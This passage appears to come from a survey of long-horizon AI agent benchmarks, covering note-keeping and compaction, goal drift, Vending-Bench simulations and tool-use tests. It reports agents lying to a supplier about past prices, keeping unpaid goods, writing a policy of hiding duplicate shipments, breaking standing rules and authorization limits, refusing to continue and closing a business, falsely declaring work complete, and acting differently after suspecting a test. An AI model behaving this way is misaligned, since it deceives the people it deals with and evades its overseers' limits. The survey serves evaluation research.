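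The fairest test of the notes is probably the one where Opus 4.6 helped itself, because the helper was no more capable than the agent. Scores rose by only about 2.5 points. A weak helper can lower an agent's performance. With an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the helper, a larger Qwen agent's average reward on another set of terminal tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, the helper raised the same agent's score on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%.

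The experiment is better evidence that scaffolding helps than that notes do. Because the helper wrote the notes, it also can't show how good the first agent's own notes would have been.

### Compaction and restarts as test conditions

Another way to test memory is to make the agent lose its context during the task. Salle and colleagues did this by lowering the number of tokens at which the harness OpenCode compacts the context. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens, and had two or fewer with a limit of 380,000.

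The token limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on replicating research papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more. The experiment used only three papers, with two runs of each at every setting.

Salle and colleagues argue that most benchmarks make compaction look harmless because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so an agent that has forgotten something can usually reread its own files. But a rule may exist only in the lost context. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't base the work on the original program. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the model had instructions from the harness to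 keep constraints. The model writes each new summary from the previous one, so a rule rarely returns once omitted. Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

An agent can therefore forget what it isn't allowed to do without its score changing. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), users report effects such as agents redoing finished work after a compaction, returning to ideas the user had rejected, or carrying out plans the user hasn't approved yet.

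The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of work. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) adds compaction to 200 existing tasks and reports that web search performance falls more at later compactions, while coding performance improves. This fits Salle and colleagues' explanation, since a coding agent's progress is saved in the code, while a searching agent's may be only in its context. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which studies data analysis, compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points. But in a group of weaker agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% with compaction.

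Restarts are a harsher test because the agent may begin with no summary. *AstronOS* (2026) compares five ways of passing earlier decisions to a fresh session, with the same model and tools each time. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) gives software agents a series of sessions and compares several kinds of memory, such as summaries and task lists, with no memory. *No Reset* (2026) instead gives an agent up to 40 unrelated tasks in one session, and the agent has to work out which of its old information still applies. Some business simulations also supply memory tools, but their results depend on many other decisions.

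### Keeping, erasing and swapping the notes

The most direct way to measure the value of notes is to change them and nothing else. The tester lets an agent work until its context is cleared, then makes three copies of the run. The agent's notes are intact in the first copy, the note files are present but empty in the second, and they contain notes of about the same length from another run in the third. The machine, the model and the remaining budget are identical in all three.

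Suppose an experimenter does this with 100 tasks and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Notes after the reset | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent's own | 60 |
| Erased | 45 |
| From another run | 40 |

The agent completed 60 tasks with its own notes, 45 without notes, and 40 with the wrong notes. Its own notes therefore helped it complete 15 more tasks than it did without any. The wrong notes led it to complete 5 fewer, which suggests that it sometimes relied on them without checking. If the last two results were equal, the agent would probably be ignoring notes that don't fit its task. If all three were equal, either the notes would be useless or the agent could recover everything from its other files.

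Luo and colleagues ran this experiment in September 2026 with a four-billion-parameter model that they had trained to keep notes in files. The tasks covered shopping, coding, online research and machine learning. In the shopping tasks, for example, the agent makes six purchases that depend on one another, and the harness clears the conversation after each one. The agent has to write a short file before each clearing, and it can later open any file it has saved.

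On average, erasing the agents' notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from a different task of the same kind lowered it by 11.5. Both changes lowered the success rate in all four kinds of tasks. Erasing notes caused the largest drop in shopping tasks, at 29.4 points, while replacing them caused the largest drop in research tasks, at 16.7.

On average, then, agents did slightly better with the wrong notes than with no notes, possibly because notes from another shopping trip still contain useful advice about how the shop works. Such general advice is more like a reusable written procedure than a record of the current task.

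The coding results show why it isn't enough to count how often an agent writes and reads notes. The agent lost its context at least once in 94 of the 128 coding tests. It saved a file and read it back in all 94, but completed only 12 of the tasks. In most of the failed coding tests, the agent submitted a fix that didn't work, so better notes might not have helped.

The same group repeated the comparison in November with a new set of tasks in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026). Agents again did best with their own notes, worse with another run's and worst with none. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies a similar design to robots, with a control in which the experimenters removed each robot's memory and put the same memory back. The robots still succeeded in 95 of 96 trials, so the swap itself did almost no harm, and any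 larger effect had to come from the content of the memory.

These experiments used small models, and the effect may differ considerably in a leading model with a million-token context window. There are signs that training in note-keeping helps on ordinary benchmarks. In the November study, this training raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score from 23.1% to 38.0% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that don't need a network, putting it ahead of a 35-billion-parameter model that hadn't received the training. But the training may also have made the model better at command-line work in general. Erasing the model's notes halfway through the Terminal-Bench tasks would show how much of the gain depends on them.

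## Tests of whether agents hold to a goal over a long run

An agent can keep accurate notes and still work towards the wrong result if it doesn't check each new step against its original goal. Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from its goal over time "goal drift". Newer models mostly resist drift when their instructions are clear. However, several continued a mistake from another agent's history, and some coding agents dropped a standing rule after reading comments that argued against it. Tests that use simulated businesses run for much longer, but profit also depends on business skill and luck, so it is an imperfect measure of whether an agent kept to its goal.

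### Four abilities and what the final state reveals

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to a new server without changing the customer records. The job requires four abilities, and a check of the finished shop would catch only some of the failures.

| Ability | Example of a failure | Would a check of the finished shop catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the goal into steps | The agent never moves the product photos | Yes, if a test looks for them |
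| Keeping constraints in force | It edits customer records to get past an error | Only if a test compares the records, and not if the agent changes them back |
| Revising the plan when facts change | It sets up a payment service that has since closed | Yes, if the tests reflect the change |
| Knowing when the work is finished | It stops before trying a purchase, or keeps adjusting a shop that already works | Only if the shop ends up broken |

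A failed check also doesn't show which ability was missing, so a tester has to read the record of the run or design a task that tests one ability.

### Planning an everyday request

Zheng and colleagues tested their harness on AgentIF-OneDay, which has 104 everyday tasks of three kinds. In some, the agent must follow a long, explicit procedure. In others, it must infer a rule from attached files, and in the rest it must change an existing document while keeping everything else consistent. A language model judges 767 separate points, and the agent loses credit for certain mistakes. With the full harness, GLM-5.2 did about equally well on all three kinds, scoring between 0.818 and 0.829.

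Splitting up the request and checking the finished work were equally helpful, but splitting added about ten minutes to the average run, while checking added only two. Checking alone also cut the number of tasks that scored zero from nine to two. With both stages the number was five, so some of that improvement may be chance.

A program can grade a plan more exactly than a language model can if every requirement is a number or a fact the program can look up. For a trip, it could check that the total cost is under $900, that each museum is open when the traveler arrives and that no bookings overlap. The agent has to consider these requirements together, because a cheaper flight might land after the museum closes. If the agent has the whole request at the start and nothing changes, the task tests whether it can make a plan that meets the requirements, but not whether it can revise one.

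### Goal drift in a simulated fund

The best-known drift experiment, in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), put agents in charge of a fictional company's stock portfolio. Each agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, gave it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no orders to change goals. Every stock suited one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

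The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without any:

drift = (share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure) − (same share under pressure)

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero, and the maximum is 1.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did worse with the profit goal, both scoring above 0.9. Drift nearly disappeared when Arike and colleagues added a few sentences that called the stated goal the agent's only one and instructed it to ignore the other completely. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the prompt, since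 a fund manager told to maximize profits might still think stakeholders' complaints deserve some weight.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues scored inaction separately and found that agents drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones of the wrong kind.

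To look for a cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with filler text of the same length. Drift fell in nearly every case, so the length of the context doesn't seem to be the main problem. They also replaced only the agent's own replies with meaningless sentences, and drift rose with the number of these replies. An agent whose context shows it doing the same thing dozens of times may continue the pattern. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

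Arike and colleagues also asked each agent to name its goal at the end of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in most runs. Asking was an easy way to detect drift in these models, though later results show that an agent can name the right goal and still not act on it. Because Sonnet already did so well, they advise against using their test to compare future models.

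### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their score depends on what the agent currently holds, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent with $8 million in the right stocks and $2 million in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Under the original kind of pressure, all the newer models had a drift of about zero for 30 steps.

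Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 steps, until it had drifted from its goal, and had a newer model take over with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually recognized the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully. In a longer test with a temporary goal, several models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones they had inherited.

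This matters in practice for any harness that passes a long job from one agent to another, since the new agent may take its predecessor's mistakes as the way to do the job. But the main takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini history, and the newest models tested date from 2025. Clearer prompts also helped in some cases. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when told that the budget included the stocks it already held.

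Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where they were told to treat insured patients first while deaths and staff messages pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instruction. A low drift score here means that sicker patients without insurance had to wait, so low drift isn't always desirable.

### Standing rules under pressure

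A coding agent often works under rules that apply to every task in a project. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put one such rule in an agent's instructions and gave the agent 12 features to build. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule.

GPT-5 mini had the steepest rise in violations, from none of its ten runs at the start to all ten by the ninth feature. Its rule was to save time by relying on a stored login instead of rechecking the user's access, while the comments favored rechecking. Comments about speed or convenience were much less likely to make agents break rules that favored security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because comments led it to export personal data without anonymizing the records.

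Some of these violations are debatable. The strongest comments looked like official notices that the legal department had banned the practice, and a human programmer who found one might well stop and ask. The experiment counts a refusal as neither following nor breaking the rule, so an agent gets no credit for asking. But an agent that switches to the safer option without telling anyone has still overridden its instructions, and a saboteur could exploit that with a fake notice.

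Agents that break a limit on a task also tend to break it again when the task is rerun. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and checked whether agents did more than they were allowed to do. Three models overstepped in more than half of all runs. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

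The loss of rules during compaction, described in the section on notes, doesn't explain every violation either. Salle and colleagues found that agents that cheated in ProgramBench runs began doing so before the first compaction, while the rules were still in context.

### A year with a vending machine

Business simulations are the longest of these tests. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent could email wholesalers, search the web and check its stock and bank balance. A second agent did the physical work of filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. The main agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but had a scratchpad and two databases for notes.

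Each action moved the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the price, weather, season and day of the week. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, while one person with no preparation made $844 in a single five-hour attempt. But two of Sonnet's runs lost money, and the worst ended with $476. Every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

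Most of the breakdowns began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead concluded that the system had failed and announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fees continued, it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on. o3-mini made the same mistake, and later spent about 1,300 messages writing that it would use a tool without ever calling it.

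Running out of context doesn't seem to be the main cause. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its history first reached the 30,000-token limit, and across nine models the two dates were almost unrelated (correlation 0.167). GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger limit. A lack of notes wasn't the obvious problem either, since Sonnet wrote a summary every day but never read any of them.

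*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, runs for a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version. It is scored only on its final bank balance.

The table combines the leaderboard as of September 23, 2026, with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs, with a margin where the leaderboard lists one.

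| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

The best models now stay in business for the whole year and make a large profit. The margins of error are too wide for the $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to be meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score, which GPT-6 Astra set. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having a person play the game.

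### Profit, skill and luck

Vending-Bench was meant to measure coherence, but an agent could work steadily towards profit all year and still earn little because it pays too much for soda. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and find good prices. Steady tool use suggests that an agent is still pursuing its goal, while finding good prices is mostly business skill.

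Claude Opus 5.5 leads the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results described earlier but comes seventh here. It may be weaker over runs longer than the eight-hour maximum for Terminal-Bench tasks, or it may just be a worse negotiator, and we can't tell which from the final balance.

In November, Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model suspected it was being tested and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, including how the simulation calculates sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy to be a trap and customer complaints to be test questions. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may reflect its reaction to a simulation more than how it would run a shop.

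The balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had paid its previous one about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. Under the system prompt, only the bank balance counts, so all three agents were still pursuing their assigned goal. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a high score didn't require dishonesty.

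*RetailBench* (2026) simulates a supermarket, where the agent sets prices, chooses suppliers, restocks shelves and deals with aging stock, customer feedback and limited cash. Only a few of the seven models stayed in business for the full 180 days. Even the best ended far behind an "oracle" strategy in sales and net worth, though the oracle has information that the agents lack, so they could not be expected to match it. *RetailBench* attributes the poor results to missing information, shallow decisions and the lack of a consistent long-term policy, but only the last is clearly a failure to hold to a goal.

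*AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending simulation, reports that some evaluations look beyond the final outcome, for example by tracing gains and losses to the agent's actions. A business simulation could isolate goal-keeping better if every agent started with the same suppliers, prices and written strategy. The tester could then measure how long each agent kept following the strategy while the strategy still worked, and the results would depend much less on bargaining skill.

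### Stopping too early or too late

Sonnet's decision to close its business is an extreme case of stopping too early. More commonly, agents stop too early by declaring unfinished work complete, as GPT-5.5 often did in OSWorld 2.0.

Some benchmarks hide this weakness by not letting the agent stop. Agents tend to quit early on PaperBench, where they have to reproduce a research paper's results. Salle and colleagues therefore used a version of the harness that sends a message whenever the model stops calling tools, telling it to take the next step and that it has plenty of time left. Vending-Bench sends a similar reminder. These reminders make sense for measuring research or business ability, but the score then shows little about whether the agent would have finished unprompted.

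Stopping too late is harder to notice, because an agent that finishes at step 80 and keeps changing its work until step 200 usually gets the same grade as one that stops at step 80. A tester could save a copy of the machine after every step and run the verifier on each copy. The first copy that passes would show when the work was done, and the number of steps after it would show how late the agent stopped. A few extra steps aren't a fault if the agent is checking its result.

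### Goals that the agent chooses or the user changes

In all these tests, someone else decides what the agent should achieve. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* instead lets agents choose their own businesses and run them with real money. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Another business, which offered same-day funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503.

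An agent that did nothing would presumably have lost less than any of them, so a ranking by profit over three days mainly rewards caution and is poor evidence of which agent chose the best business. Andon Labs also set the overall goal of making a profit. None of these experiments tests whether an agent with a vague assignment, such as improving a company's website, can choose sensible goals and keep to them for weeks.

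Tests of goals that change midway are also rare. In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, new messages change the requirements. Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then replaced that goal with low emissions by editing its system prompt, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first.

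Real users who change their minds are more likely to send a message than to edit the system prompt, and other people may send messages too. An agent has to accept a correction from the person in charge and resist the same request from someone with no authority over the job. Most drift tests reward an agent only for resisting new requests, while the reversal test rewards it only for changing course. A better test would put both kinds of message into one long run, so that agents would fail if they always obeyed the latest message or never changed course.

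## Tests of whether agents find, learn and build tools

An agent can stay focused on its goal and still fail because it lacks the right tool or can't work out how to use it. Agents have become good at using the tools they are given. The best models now complete about 80% of the tasks in the Tool Decathlon benchmark, up from a best score below 40% in 2025. They do much worse when they have to search a large collection of tools, some of which fail. In one experiment, agents scored lower when they used procedures they had written for themselves.

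### From a described tool to a new one

A tool is anything an agent can call on to do part of a job, such as a function that looks up an order, a command-line program or a script. Tests of tool use differ in how much they supply:

| What the agent has to do | What it starts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call a described tool | A suitable tool and its description | Look up an order by its number |
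| Choose among many tools | Dozens or thousands of descriptions | Find the tool that returns a refund status |
| Learn an unfamiliar tool | The program and its manual | Use Terminal-Bench's custom encryption program |
| Install a missing tool | A machine that can download software | Add a library for reading scanned documents |
| Write a tool for later | A place to save files | Write a script that can check any server |

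Giving an agent fewer ready-made tools doesn't always make a task harder, because a model may find it easier to write a ten-line script than to pick the right function out of a thousand.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that human experts disagreed with the automatic verdict on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%) from four families of tool-calling benchmarks. They disagreed this often even though calling a described tool should be the easiest ability to grade, since a program can compare the call or its result with the correct one. A lead of a few points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one model calls tools better than another.

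### Long jobs across applications in the Tool Decathlon

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 108 tasks across 32 applications, from calendars and email to company databases and online shops. In one task, the agent looks through an inbox for homework, downloads the attached Python files and runs them. It then enters a grade of 10 in the course software if a file works and 0 if it doesn't. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts.

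The applications have 604 tools in total. Each task loads only the applications it needs and all their tools, so the agent chooses among 28 to 128 tools, or about 70 on average.

The instructions are short and leave things out, as a real user's might. In one task, the agent must update a table of job candidates from their resumes, but it isn't told how to format the entries or where to find out which jobs are still open, so it has to look at the existing entries and search the workspace. Two thirds of the tasks start with data already in the applications, such as a course with dozens of students.

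Each task has its own script that checks the final state. If the right answer changes over time, as with a train schedule, the script can look up the current answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues ran every task three times and reported both the share solved in all three runs (pass^3) and the share solved at least once.

The final version of the benchmark, Toolathlon-Verified, came out in June 2026, after people had reviewed its prompts, answers and checks. Anthropic ran it in its own harness and reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 5. The table also includes the best result from 2025, which comes from the original tasks.

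| Model | Pass rate | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original tasks) | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |

The models have become more consistent as well as more successful. Sonnet 4.5's result varied between trials on about 31% of tasks, and Opus 5's on about 14%. Some of the improvement must come from the repaired tasks and the different harness, though these are unlikely to account for most of the 42 points.

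The benchmark no longer separates the strongest of these models. Out of 324 trials, Opus 5 passed about two more than Opus 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 5 never solved 14 tasks, but some of those may be impossible to pass, because Anthropic found a few faulty checks and left them in. For example, one expected answer refers to a code repository that has since been renamed.

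The official leaderboard lists Opus 4.8 at 76.2% and Sonnet 5 at 71.6%, about 3 points lower than in Anthropic's runs. Anthropic traced the gap to attempts in which the official harness produced no run, which the leaderboard counts as failures. Opus 4.8 had 11 such attempts.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also looked at two kinds of tool error. An agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, which the leading models rarely did even in 2025. Or it may call a real tool that returns an error, perhaps because an argument was wrong. Models that got more of these errors weren't clearly less successful overall, possibly because an agent can learn how a tool works from its error messages. Still, most models did worse in runs with errors than in runs without them.

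Most models also succeeded less often when a tool returned a long output, such as a whole web page or every row of a database, even though many of the tasks were simple ones like comparing prices.

### Searching a large collection in PlanBench-XL

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can plan when they can't see most of their tools. The benchmark has 1,665 tools and 327 tasks about a retail business. At each turn the agent can search for tools, call one it has found, or give its final answer. A search returns at most 30 tools, and the agent has 100 turns.

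Each tool turns some kinds of information into others. Suppose an agent knows a customer's name and wants the status of a refund. It could search backward from the goal and find `get_refund_status(order_id)`, which requires an order number. It could also search forward from the name and find a tool that returns a customer number, then another that lists the customer's orders. Once the two searches meet, the agent has a plan. After each successful call:

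what the agent knows = what it knew before + what the tool returned

The real tasks are longer than this example. Their shortest solutions take five to nine different tool calls, and agents average about 25 turns.

Liu and colleagues used a program to find the sequences of tool calls that would solve each candidate task, and discarded tasks that had no solution. The verifier checks that the agent's answer is correct and came from a valid tool call. The customer records contain invented values that an agent can't guess, so it has to use the tools.

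In a harder mode, the benchmark blocks some of the useful tools but always leaves at least one way to solve the task. When the agent searches for a blocked tool, it gets a replacement with one of three problems:

- The tool returns an error message, such as one saying that the service is unavailable.
- It returns a useless value without any warning, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- It does something related but different, such as returning the status of the order instead of the refund.

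GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the tasks correctly with no blocking. Its score fell to about 30% when only one route to the answer remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message. In the Raman run in Terminal-Bench, the agent similarly accepted impossible numbers because its software had returned them normally.

It isn't clear how much of the drop to 11.36% comes from failing to notice the faulty tools. The agent also has to complete a longer series of calls, which would lower its score even if every tool worked. Removing the blocked tools without replacing them would separate the two effects, because the agent would still need the longer series of calls but would have no faulty tools to notice.

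*PlanBench-XL* is also artificial in ways that make it both easier and harder than real work. Language models generated the tools and the customer records. Besides the blocked tools, the collection contains unreliable ones that are labelled as unreliable in their descriptions, a warning that real software companies rarely give. But an agent in the benchmark can only search, call tools and answer. With a shell, it might get around a broken tool by writing its own.

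AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests search in a more realistic setting. The agent gets one instruction in a simulated company with 47 applications and must search for the functions it needs. It then makes dozens of interdependent calls while following several layers of company policy. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 completed 26.0% of the tasks, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5 and 17.0% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored over 80% on Toolathlon-Verified, where it didn't have to search for its tools. Search can't explain the whole gap, because the policies and planted distractions also make AutomationBench harder.

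### Learning from written procedures in SkillsBench

An agent that has found a tool may still not know how an expert would use it. Many harnesses now let users install "skills" to provide this knowledge. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for one kind of job, and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. The agent reads the instructions when it considers them relevant.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills written by people help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness tried every task three times with the skills and three times without, and a test script marked each attempt as pass or fail. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and 28 would take longer.

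A skill could easily give away the answer, so people wrote the skills independently of the tasks. Automatic checks rejected any that contained a task's file names, special numbers or solution commands. The task instructions never mention which skill to use.

The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Since an agent that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, the study also reports a normalized gain:

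normalized gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went from 43.0% to 61.2%. It gained 18.2 points out of a possible 57.0, so its normalized gain is about 32%.

Skills helped most in fields where models probably had less relevant training data, adding 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed a complicated method when a simple one would have worked.

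The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than a user would see on a typical job, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The experiment also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so it can't completely rule out an effect of the extra context.

Users also have to install the right skills, and an agent then has to choose among them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most evidence on skills comes from tests where someone picked the right one in advance. It is designed to compare agents that have no skill, agents given a chosen skill and agents that choose from an installed library, each with and without memory of earlier work. The tasks come from materials science and biology, and the paper doesn't report results yet.

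### Installing a missing tool

Benchmarks rarely score tool installation separately. Many Terminal-Bench agents install software during a task, but the verifier usually checks only what they produce with it. To install a tool, an agent has to notice that it needs one, find a suitable package that works on its machine, and deal with any errors.

Some test suites let agents install software for some tasks but not others. In Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests, Claude can usually download the libraries it needs, but in ProteinGym, where it predicts how mutations affect a protein, it has only a shell and a file editor. Comparing the scores wouldn't show how much installing software helps, because the tasks are different. Measuring that would require running the same tasks twice, with downloads allowed and then blocked. An agent that did equally well both times either didn't need the packages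 or could write substitutes.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

*SkillsBench* also tested three of the 18 combinations by having the agent write its own skills for a task, using a skill-writing guide from Anthropic, and then try to solve the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
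|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Li, Liu and colleagues read the records of these runs and found several causes. Some agents never opened the skills they had written. For others, writing the skills took effort away from the task. Some skills also contained errors presented as fact, which the agents followed.

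Only the last of these problems shows that an agent wrote a bad skill. The experiment also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had to write instructions for a job before trying it. A person who had never processed seismic data would probably write a poor guide to it, but might write a good one after struggling with it for a week. The result is a good reason not to ask an agent for a skill in advance, but much weaker evidence about skills based on experience.

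Later projects, including SkillRevise, CoEvoSkills and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), try to improve skills automatically. All three report scores on *SkillsBench*, but they used different versions with 86, 85 and 87 tasks. The version in *Evolve Where It Matters* shares 79 tasks with the one in SkillRevise, and some of those have new instructions, skills or environments. A higher score in one paper therefore doesn't mean its method is better, although comparisons within a paper are still useful if every method ran on the same tasks.

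### Why a shell is enough to make tools

An agent with a shell needs no special function for making tools, because it can write a program to a file and run it. Suppose the agent setting up five servers writes a script called `check.sh` that takes a server's name, logs in and tests the connection. It can then check all five with one line:

`for s in web1 web2 web3 db1 db2; do ./check.sh $s; done`

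The script is now a tool, like those that came with the machine. The agent can use it again after a compaction, and anyone else with access to the folder can use it too.

A pass rate doesn't show whether an agent found, learned or built a tool. If the task is to set up five servers, for example, a verifier that only checks whether they work gives the same grade to an agent that wrote a script, one that typed the same commands five times and one that found a suitable program online. Leftover scripts aren't reliable evidence either, because agents write many scripts that they run only once and may delete useful ones while tidying up.

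The record of commands is better evidence. A tester could use it to count the programs an agent wrote and later ran on a different input. This count would show reuse, but not whether the reuse saved any work.

### Testing whether a tool pays off later

A direct test would use a family of related tasks. For example, a company might receive delivery records from twenty suppliers in an unusual file format. After the agent processes one supplier's records, the harness would clear its context and start a fresh container for the next supplier, keeping only a folder of scripts.

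As in the experiments on notes, the tester would run the later tasks with the agent's own scripts, with an empty folder, and with scripts from an unrelated family. Any written notes should be the same in all three cases, or the test would partly measure memory again. The later files should differ from the first one, perhaps with a new currency or a missing column, so that a script that works only on the original file doesn't help.

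The tester should count the cost of building the tool as well. The number of later tasks needed to recover that cost is:

n = extra cost of building the tool / (cost per task without it − cost per task with it)

If a reusable script takes 90,000 extra tokens to write and test, and reduces the tokens needed for each later task from 50,000 to 20,000, the savings match the extra tokens after three tasks. With only two tasks left, the agent would be right not to write it. A benchmark that rewarded agents for making more tools would therefore encourage them to waste tokens. A more informative benchmark would vary the number of later tasks, tell the agent how many to expect, and check whether it builds a tool only when doing so would save tokens overall.

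SkillLearnBench, a 2026 benchmark that *Evolve Where It Matters* also uses, is close to this design. It evaluates methods for generating skills and groups its tasks into families with several examples each, so a tester can check whether a skill works on more than one example. But testing a method that always generates a skill doesn't show whether an agent would write one without being asked.

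## Measuring task length in human working time

A score of 60% on one benchmark can be more impressive than 90% on another, because scores depend on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. The best agents' 50% horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. Reanalyses have mostly confirmed that this growth is exponential, but the estimate for any one agent could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

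### Timing the people

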